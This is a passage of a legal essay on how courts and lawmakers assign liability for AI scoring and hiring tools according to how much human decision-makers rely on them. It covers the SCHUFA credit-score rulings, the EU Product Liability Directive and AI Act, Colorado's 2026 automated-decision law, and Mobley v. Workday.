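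The protection can disappear when no doctor makes such a decision. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave an eight-month-old girl an oral polio vaccine, and the girl developed polio. Wyeth had included a warning with the vaccine, but the nurse did not pass it on to the girl's parents. The appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure a warning reached them, because it had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine to whoever came in, without a doctor considering whether it suited each patient.

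Under *Reyes*, a maker's protection under the learned intermediary doctrine depends on whether it should have expected a medical professional to exercise individual judgment or merely hand over the product. Courts have mostly limited the doctrine to drugs and medical devices, so it wouldn't directly help the developer of a credit-scoring tool. If they extended it to loans, a loan officer with ninety seconds per file would be more like the nurse in *Reyes* than a prescribing doctor.

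The doctrine is also limited to warnings. A doctor's expertise doesn't excuse a manufacturer that contaminates its pills, and by the same reasoning a loan officer's expertise shouldn't excuse a developer whose tool counts repaid loans as unpaid.

### Telling users to check

A developer that could be liable for reliance will want to tell people not to rely on its product. In *Hedley Byrne*, a disclaimer defeated the claim. But English courts can now strike down an unreasonable disclaimer under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, and the House of Lords did so in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). A surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that someone had removed the support for a chimney. The buyer paid for the valuation and received a copy, which disclaimed all responsibility to her. She bought the house, and the chimney later fell in. The judges held the surveyor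 liable, partly because surveyors knew that most people buying such houses relied on the lender's valuation and didn't pay for their own survey.

Courts have begun to consider disclaimers on AI output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 on a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its output falsely described Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had also displayed a message that it couldn't open the link the journalist provided, and OpenAI warned in its terms that output might be wrong. The journalist soon found that the story was false and never published it.

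The court ruled for OpenAI. It relied on the warnings to hold that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also based its ruling on Walters's failure to show that OpenAI was careless and his concession that he had suffered no actual damage. The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that a warning alone protects a developer, especially when a reader believes the output.

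A year later, Munich's regional court gave much less weight to an invitation to check. Its judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

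Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this doesn't normally free a speaker from liability for a false statement. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview was complete and understandable by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to look further. The court added that if everyone had to check every link anyway, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

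This last point is a strong argument against many disclaimers. A developer can't reasonably sell a product as a way to save people from checking and then defend itself by saying that they should have checked.

However, the Munich ruling has limits. It is an interim injunction, which under German law does not require fault, so it doesn't decide whether Google would have to pay damages. The publisher had also notified Google of the error before suing, and the court left open whether a duty to check might begin only with such a notice. Google both developed the model and presented its output to the public, with no deployer in between. According to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, so a higher court may still reverse the decision.

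Another German court has already followed it. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, Pfitzer (2026) reports that a court in Aachen issued an injunction on 24 September 2026 after Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor had complained to Google twice, and the court thought that Google could have discovered the mistake simply by putting his objections to its own AI.

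A Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries on 1 June. A perfume company had complained that Google's summaries used its trademarks when listing cheap imitations. The court refused an injunction because Google neither steered the content of the text nor made it look like part of its own commercial communication (LG Berlin II, 2026). The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents this as the opposite conclusion to Munich's. The two courts did describe the technology very differently, but they were also answering different legal questions. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had "used" a trademark, which under EU law requires control over the use. Nobody had asked it to stop a false statement about a person or company.

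*Walters* and the Munich case also differ in whose reliance counted. The Georgia court considered a reasonable reader who knew what the journalist knew, and the journalist had good reason to be suspicious. The Munich court considered ordinary users, most of whom would read the overview and move on. A disclaimer is therefore likely to protect a developer better if its customers are few, expert and used to checking answers than if they mostly accept the first answer they see.

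### Choosing to rely and having no choice

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks little of it does. The article analyses AI liability in terms of economic costs and benefits, and treats voluntary reliance on an AI system separately from the liability of developers and deployers to outsiders. For example, a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle has some control over the risk, while a patient may not know that the hospital is using AI.

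This separation makes good economic sense. The lender can test a scoring tool on old loans, compare it with a rival's, demand a warranty or pay less for a tool without one. If the tool gives bad scores, the lender loses money and has a reason to buy a better one. The applicant can't do any of this, and neither the developer nor the lender bears his loss unless the law makes them. From this point of view, the law of negligent misrepresentation is nearly backwards, because it gives a claim to the lender, which could have protected itself by contract, and generally refuses one to the applicant.

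However, reliance can be voluntary for the lender, which chose the tool, but not for its officer, who may have to use it to keep her job.

Herbosch argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and calls for targeted refinements, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, whereas a claim about bad design usually depends on whether the design was reasonable. Under Herbosch's proposal, the developer of the scoring tool could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen its data with ordinary care.

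Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, is much less satisfied with existing law. A "human in the loop" is someone involved in a particular decision alongside an algorithm, like the loan officer. Tschider accepts that such people can be essential to how a system works or help make it safer, but argues that companies also use them to absorb liability. Defendants in product cases have long blamed human error, and a human in the loop gives them more chances to do so. Contracts make this worse by limiting the developer's liability or shifting it to the customer. In the worst case, the argument about the human's mistake replaces any real examination of whether the product was safe.

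Tschider therefore proposes a statute that would shift liability to the "humans outside the loop", who choose the data, design the system and test it. The statute would regulate their work and give injured people a right to sue. This is attractive for the fault in the code in the lender's case, because the engineers were the people who could have found it.

But the lender's managers, who set the officers' workload, don't review individual applications either. If a statute moved all the liability to the developer, the managers would have less reason to give their officers more time. A better statute would stop the developer from using an officer's predictable mistakes as a defence against the applicant, but still let the developer recover part of the damages from the lender.

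### The new EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 takes roughly this approach for some kinds of harm. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The biggest change for AI developers is that the new directive expressly makes software a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. (It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.) An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

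Several of the directive's provisions concern reliance, at least indirectly. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals, which explain the provisions, extend this to some kinds of misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. Mistakes caused by automation bias seem to belong in the same category. Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer has little room to defend itself by pointing to one in the manual.

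Two further rules from the 1985 directive now clearly apply to software. A developer can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the third party's role doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the victim, much as under joint and several liability. If a defective tool misses a tumour and a careless radiologist accepts its report, the patient can still claim full damages from the developer, though the court can reduce them if the patient was also at fault.

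The directive does not fully settle whether a wrong answer is a defect. Its recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court had already taken that view in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A scan-reading tool is software, but the report it produces is information. Courts will probably treat a wrong report as evidence that the tool itself is defective, since otherwise the directive would hardly cover diagnostic software at all. They may find it harder to call a chatbot defective for repeating the horseradish advice.

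These questions make no difference to the refused applicant. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Its recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss and discrimination, so it would not help him recover his $5,000, even though the tool was defective and the officer did what the developer should have expected.

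## How does European law tie a provider's duties to its customers' deference?

The refused applicant's best chance in Europe may be data-protection law, which allows compensation for purely financial loss. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, which holds records on 67.9 million people, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics, estimates from the group's past behaviour how likely that person is to repay, and sells the score to banks and other businesses. SCHUFA is a developer in the sense used so far, and a bank that buys its scores is a deployer.

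### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018, a woman whom the courts call OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, a German lender. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA had no negative entries about her payments. When OQ asked SCHUFA about her data, the company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ challenged the commissioner in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

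The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice treated this as a ban that applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, the ban would not have applied to it.

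The judges went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. They read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was automated profiling.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The bank therefore drew "strongly" on the score, so the score itself affected the applicant significantly.

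The bank's reliance matters only to the third condition. A loan officer who reads every file doesn't make SCHUFA's calculation any less automated, but if she often departs from the score, it may no longer affect applicants significantly. The bank doesn't have to rely on the score alone for the condition to be met, so an officer's signature does not by itself protect SCHUFA. The judges did not say how strong the reliance has to be.

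The finding about refusals is also weaker evidence of reliance than it appears. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because those people also have unpaid debts that it can see for itself.

### The missing explanation

The Court of Justice read Article 22 this broadly to close a gap. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe this information, because it would have made no decision. The bank might owe it but generally wouldn't have it. In the lender's case, the officer could tell the applicant that he scored 38, but not that the tool had counted a repaid loan as unpaid.

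Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, and the applicant would lose rights he would have had if the bank had calculated the score itself. This is a good reason to make the bureau explain its score, but a less obvious reason to make that duty depend on how strongly the bank relied on the score, since the bank can't explain it even if it only glanced at it. The threshold makes more sense as a way to reserve the extra duties for scores that do serious damage.

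A bureau whose score counts as an automated decision needs one of the three exceptions and, apart from a few cases, can't base the score on sensitive data such as health or religion. If it relies on a national law that authorises scoring, that law must require suitable statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The person scored must also be able to give their own view, challenge the result and have a human at the bureau intervene. The refused applicant could therefore send his bank letter straight to the developer and ask someone there to look at it.

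Below the threshold, the bureau still has the GDPR's ordinary duties, including the duty to keep personal data accurate.

### Proving that the score decided

The Court of Justice had accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank relied heavily on the score, so German courts in later cases had to decide how a rejected customer could prove such reliance, and they soon disagreed. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Leipzig held in May 2024 that an abstract risk of heavy reliance was enough. That is close to a rule based on foreseeable reliance, since any bureau should expect some banks to follow its scores. In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg inferred heavy reliance from the commercial use of the scores and from letters that banks had written.

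A month later, the regional court in Bayreuth set out a fuller argument in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, and all had refused. The court presumed that the banks had relied heavily on SCHUFA's scores because they had paid for them, and left it to SCHUFA to show otherwise. It also thought a bank handling small loans in bulk would hardly ever re-examine an application after a bad score, though it might treat the score as one factor among several for a large loan. SCHUFA offered no evidence of how the banks had decided. The court awarded the woman €3,000 for non-financial harm and ordered SCHUFA to tell her, for each item of data it had used, what her score would have been without that item.

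Paying for a score shows that a bank finds it useful, but not that the score determines the bank's decisions. The argument about small loans is better, because a bank probably earns too little on a €3,000 loan to pay for a careful review of each refusal.

The higher regional courts were much stricter. In June 2025, the Nuremberg court announced that it intended to dismiss a similar claim, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). The claimant had two recorded payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. When he applied for a property loan, SCHUFA had sent the bank those facts but no score. The judges reasoned that such facts alone would normally lead a bank to refuse credit, and that a bank would also look at income, which SCHUFA has no information about. They therefore required him to prove that a score had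 been decisive in his case. Munich's higher regional court took the same approach three weeks later in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), where the claimant had not identified any decision that rested largely on his score.

These courts were right to test reliance by asking whether the score made a difference to the decision. But they required the rejected customer to answer that question. He doesn't know how a bank weighs a score against his income, and the bank has little reason to tell him.

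OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had confirmed that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application, but argued that the score was only one of many factors. PPC Land reports that the court found this reliance sufficient whether or not other factors affected the decision. The bank used a scorecard designed for this loan product and based partly on its own experience of defaults, because standard scores did not predict well enough for the product's customers. The court inferred that such a tailored score must carry substantial weight. It held that SCHUFA had to list the factors behind OQ's score in order of influence and explain how changes in her data would affect the score, though SCHUFA could keep its formula secret. The Hessian commissioner now had to enforce this.

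### The Federal Court of Justice

Germany's highest civil court settled much of this disagreement on 21 October 2026. The case (Pfitzer, 2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*) began with a letter in which SCHUFA listed the scores it had sent out about a man over the previous year. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more, and considered it irrelevant whether any score had harmed him.

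The Federal Court of Justice disagreed on that point. It held that a person can demand an explanation of how a score was calculated only if a third party relied largely on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A score that SCHUFA calculates only for the person's own information doesn't create that right. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the court overturned the order and sent the case back to Dresden along with three others, so SCHUFA formally won.

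But the court made heavy reliance much easier to prove. A claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent his score to a business, which made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision rested largely on the score unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges relied on the EU principle that people must be able to enforce their rights in practice, which is difficult when three parties are involved and none has all the information. They expressly departed from the stricter approach of the Nuremberg, Munich and several other courts. SCHUFA's side had argued that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves, but the judges replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

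Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the presumption to lightning and thunder: if a refusal closely follows a score, the score probably caused it. Hubrig calls this a reversal of the burden of proof, but according to Pfitzer the burden formally stays with the claimant and the bureau only has to weaken the presumption. The difference could matter in a case like the one in Nuremberg, where SCHUFA might weaken the presumption by pointing to the claimant's defaults. The presumption would not arise for the property loan, because SCHUFA had sent no score. The applicant who scored 38 would have a much stronger case, since nothing else in his file gave the lender a reason to refuse him.

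Hubrig's main criticism is that people can examine how the bureau weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Any rule based on actual reliance has this drawback, because there is no reliance to prove before the refusal. The Leipzig court's broader test avoids the problem but would cover almost every score a bureau sells. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also keeps to the narrower test. The issue on appeal in VwGH (2026) was whether a person could demand an explanation because a company might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The court repeated that the profiling must decisively guide what the third party does.

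### Conduct the bureau cannot see

Under all these rulings, a bureau's legal position depends partly on what its customers do. The Nuremberg court was cautious about this because a bureau usually doesn't know how a bank uses a score and has limited influence over that use. The bank is also subject to Article 22, and SCHUFA's contracts forbid customers to base decisions exclusively on the score. The court thought SCHUFA could trust customers to keep to those contracts until it had reason to doubt them, and that holding SCHUFA responsible in advance for customers who broke the law would be disproportionate.

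The Bayreuth court was less sympathetic to SCHUFA, which had contracts with the banks and could easily have asked them what they had done. Sometimes a bureau knows a good deal without asking. In OQ's case, TeamBank had a scorecard of its own for a single type of loan, which is strong evidence that SCHUFA should have expected the bank to rely on it.

The contractual promise also gives applicants only limited protection. The Munich court suggested that a bureau could have its customers promise not to rely exclusively on a bad score and to consider other factors too. But the test in the SCHUFA judgment is whether the customer draws strongly on the score. A bank that checks every applicant's income but still refuses everyone below a certain score has kept its promise while drawing strongly on it.

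A bureau can also meet most of the duties without knowing anything about a particular bank. It can prepare a clear explanation of each score and have staff ready to look at complaints.

The objection has more force against the ban itself. If no exception applies, SCHUFA breaks the law when it sends a score to a bank that follows it, but not when the bank barely looks at it. The GDPR lets a company avoid paying damages if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. That might help a bureau that checked whether its customers kept their promises, but probably not one that only wrote the promises into a contract.

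A law that authorises scoring on fixed conditions would remove much of this unfairness, because the bureau could meet the conditions before it knew what any bank would do. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's old provision could do this, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. A new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Its drafters meant it to give the calculation of scores a specific legal basis. The industry association Bitkom (2026) complained in February that the draft still failed to create legal certainty, and objected in particular to a complete ban on using address data.

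In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would stay, but an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. PPC Land expected approval and implementation to take years, and the existing text applies until then.

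The proposed change would help banks more than credit bureaus. The Bayreuth court held that the contract exception didn't cover SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had no contract with the woman it scored. The proposal would keep the condition that a decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, which is the basis for the test of strong reliance.

### Material influence under the AI Act

The SCHUFA judgment concerns a "controller" (a party that decides why and how to process personal data) that passes a score to another controller, so it doesn't cover every developer. SCHUFA is a controller because it calculates scores from its own records. A developer that only licenses scoring software usually isn't one if the lender runs the software on its own applicants' data. The developer in the lender's case would therefore have SCHUFA's duties if it ran a scoring service, but probably not if it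 only supplied the software.

The AI Act fills part of this gap, because it places duties on whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain listed uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and helping judges to interpret the law. Their developers must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. (Under Article 25, a deployer can take over these duties if it changes the system enough.)

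Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
3. detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
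4. prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A program that sorts a judge's case files into folders could qualify, for example, but one that suggests how the law applies to the facts could not. Under the Act's recitals, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of a decision. This threshold is lower than the one in the SCHUFA judgment. A judge who takes a program's suggestions seriously but often rejects them may not be drawing strongly on the program, yet the suggestions can still affect the substance of her rulings.

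The two laws also differ in whether they consider actual or intended reliance. Under the GDPR, a court looks back at what the bank did with a score. Under the AI Act, the developer must classify its own system before selling it, so the classification depends on how the developer intends customers to use it. The developer must also document this assessment and register the system. Judging by intended use largely avoids holding the developer responsible for conduct it can't see, but gives it a reason to describe its product as merely preparatory. Regulators can reclassify a system and fine a developer that misclassified it to escape the rules.

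Under the AI Act, however, a credit-scoring tool like the lender's is high-risk regardless of how much officers rely on it. Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, and profiling includes evaluating their finances or reliability.

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus included a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 as the new date. On that timetable, a company that only licenses credit-scoring software will not have these duties until then, however closely lenders follow its scores.

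## Which American laws and cases make the tool's role in a decision the test?

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. A company that licenses credit-scoring software will have duties in Colorado eleven months before it has them in the EU. The law covers decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, though insurers and health-care providers are exempt from much of it.

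### Material influence

Almost everything in the Act depends on whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. The Colorado General Assembly defined this in two parts:

1. The tool's output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in making the decision.
2. The output "affects the outcome", for example because the tool scores, ranks or classifies people, recommends a result, limits the deployer's options or changes its decision-making in some other significant way.

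The refused applicant's score clearly meets both parts, since nothing else in his file counted against him. Suppose another applicant has large unpaid debts and scores 30, and the officer would have refused her even without the score. The score was one of the officer's reasons, so it meets the first part. The second part is ambiguous. "Affects the outcome" suggests the score must change the decision. But the list that follows describes what the tool does, and a scoring tool also scores people the officer would have refused anyway.

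The Act lets the state's attorney general clarify the definition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two versions. Under the first, an output is too minor to count only if its effect is trifling or incidental. Under the second, it may be too minor if other information played a significantly larger role. If an officer bases her decisions mostly on income and payment history but gives some weight to the tool's score, the Act would cover the tool under the first version but might not under the second. The second version is hard to reconcile with the statute, because a factor can be much less important than the others without being trivial.

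Both versions would presume, unless someone showed otherwise, that an output was a material influence if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to this presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomes the department's choice of the second version in its draft of 6 October but argues that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so an accurate tool would trigger it more often than a poor one.

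Crenshaw is right that an officer can agree with a tool's output without relying on it. But a presumption of reliance only decides who has to produce the evidence, and that should be the lender, because it has the files and the applicant has only a letter of refusal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar presumption for much the same reason. Under the second version, the lender could rebut the presumption by showing that its officer independently reviewed other substantial information and had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself. The first version also mentioned a record of the officer's own judgment from before she saw the output. That would be better evidence, since an officer can read a whole file and still follow the score.

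The presumption is harder on the developer, which doesn't have the lender's files either. If an applicant sues both companies, the developer will need those files to show that the officer made up her own mind, but the lender may prefer that the developer pay part of the damages.

The attorney general has to adopt final rules before the Act takes effect. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

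### What the developer has to disclose

A developer covered by the Act must give each deployer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its output;
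- the information the deployer needs to explain an adverse decision.

The developer must also tell deployers about important updates. These duties depend on intended reliance, because they apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence decisions of this kind.

The lender must tell a refused applicant within thirty days what role the tool played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with its interviewers' scores. Such a statement would have been very useful to the claimants in SCHUFA, but a lender may describe the role its policy gives the score rather than the role the score has when staff spend ninety seconds on each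 file.

The refused applicant could ask the lender to correct the record of his unpaid loan, but not the score itself. He could also ask for the decision to be reviewed by someone with authority to change it, where that is commercially reasonable. He could not sue under the Act for his $5,000, because only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, a company will usually get sixty days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

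### Dividing $100,000

The Act's liability rules, in section 6-1-1707, apply to lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. A coding fault that counts everyone's repaid loans as unpaid isn't discrimination, so suppose instead that the tool gives lower scores to people from mostly Black neighbourhoods who are just as likely to repay as anyone else. A Black applicant is denied a business loan and sues both companies.

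The developer is liable only to the extent that the tool materially influenced the decision and the lender used it in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If both conditions hold, the court divides liability by relative fault. Suppose the applicant's damages are $100,000, and the court finds the lender 60% at fault because it noticed the pattern in its refusals and did nothing, and the developer 40% at fault because it never tested the tool for racial bias. The lender owes $60,000 and the developer $40,000.

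The Act doesn't create joint and several liability, so the applicant can't collect the lender's $60,000 from the developer unless some other law allows it.

The developer may have tried to avoid its share by contract. Software companies often include an indemnity clause, under which the customer promises to cover the seller's legal losses. If the lender had signed one, the developer could ordinarily pay the applicant $40,000 and then demand the same amount from the lender. Colorado voids such a clause where it would protect a company from liability for its own part in the discrimination. This gives the developer a reason to test for bias, because it can't shift that liability to its customer, though it can still buy insurance.

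Now suppose the lender's personnel department uses the same credit scores to choose new tellers, and a rejected candidate from one of those neighbourhoods wins $100,000. Because the developer never designed or sold the tool for hiring, its share under section 1707 falls from $40,000 to nothing, even though the same untested bias caused the harm. The lender would probably owe the whole $100,000, although the Act doesn't specify what happens to fault that a court would otherwise have assigned to the developer. The ban on indemnity clauses no longer protects the lender either, if the developer supplied the documents the Act requires.

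A lender might also use a tool for its intended purpose but rely on it more than the developer intended. In the original case, the cautious manual doesn't help the developer much, because the statutory list is joined by "or". Either a sales promise of ninety-second decisions or a screen configured to fill in refusals should alone be enough to make the lender's use an intended one.

But a more careful developer's manual, contract and sales team might all tell lenders to spend at least ten minutes on each file. If a lender allowed only ninety seconds, the developer could argue that it didn't intend this manner of use and so owes nothing. If a court agreed, heavier reliance would have reduced the developer's liability to zero, when a reliance rule is supposed to increase it. Under section 1707, it wouldn't matter that any sensible developer would have expected some lenders to hurry. The Act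 doesn't affect other kinds of liability, so a negligence claim could still rest on what the developer should have foreseen.

### The law Colorado repealed

Senate Bill 26-189 replaces a 2024 act that Byte Back (2026) describes as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The 2024 act applied to "high-risk" systems, which made an important decision or were a substantial factor in one. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The output did not have to actually affect the outcome, so a developer could apply this test before selling a system.

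Under the 2024 act, developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The law firm Davis Polk says the new act drops this duty and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

The loss of the duty of care matters most for testing. Under the 2024 act, a developer that never tested its tool for racial bias might have been breaking the law before anyone was denied a loan. Under the new act, a developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but one that never tests will know of very few. The Department of Law seems to have noticed this problem, because its August notice asked whether developers should have to disclose that they have done no testing. Failing to test can still increase a developer's share of fault in a discrimination case, but only after someone has been harmed, has found out and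 has sued.

The 2024 act never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to challenge it. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended. The legislature has since repealed the provisions xAI originally challenged, so the suit is a threat to the new Act only if xAI can direct its arguments at the new Act too.

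California set a much higher threshold for its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must also follow from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules cover a tool only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making. It doesn't if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If a loan officer carefully reads each file and gives the score moderate weight, the tool would therefore fall outside California's rules, but probably not Colorado's.

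### Workday and the employer's agent

Courts have also had to decide what role a tool played when applying laws that predate AI hiring tools by decades. The most important case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and got none. Rejections often came within minutes, and one arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

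In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. That made his case harder, because the main federal laws against employment discrimination mostly regulate employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer. But those laws define an employer to include its "agent", and Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed that argument to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. On the facts Mobley alleged, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, rejecting some applicants and recommending others, and its software was not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". She also saw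 nothing in the federal statutes that distinguished delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person.

Judge Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet would determine who was rejected, and the employer might follow it in every case, but its maker would not be the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion. The comparison shows that, under the ruling, even complete reliance on a tool does not make its developer responsible unless the developer also supplied some of the judgment.

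The lender's scoring tool would fall on the same side of this line as Workday's. Although the lender decided to refuse people who were likely to default, the developer decided how to judge that likelihood.

The case grew in May 2025, when Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age-discrimination claim. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) reports that Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, which might make this the largest group action of its kind. In January 2026, Workday asked the court to dismiss the next version of the complaint. It argued that an earlier decision allowing job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination had relied on courts' practice of deferring to government agencies, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The district court answered that the earlier decision had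 not depended on such deference. On 27 March, Workday sought permission to appeal immediately, and the plaintiffs' third amended complaint is dated the same day.

In September 2026, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years. The court has decided only that Workday could be an agent if the allegations are true. It has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

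California's own law goes further. The state's Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that a company that did medical screening for employers could itself be liable for discrimination as their agent. Chang notes that under regulations from October 2025, anyone who does part of an employer's traditional work on its behalf counts as its agent, even if software makes some or all of the decisions. This is very close to Judge Lin's reasoning, but because it is in a regulation, a plaintiff in California doesn't first have to persuade a court to accept it.

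### How much weight the recommendation carries

Chang defends Judge Lin's result against an objection from agency law. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer can't even see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that the employer only needs the right to control the agent, whether or not it uses that right. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule individual rejections. Similarly, a lawyer is her client's agent even though the client doesn't understand everything she does.

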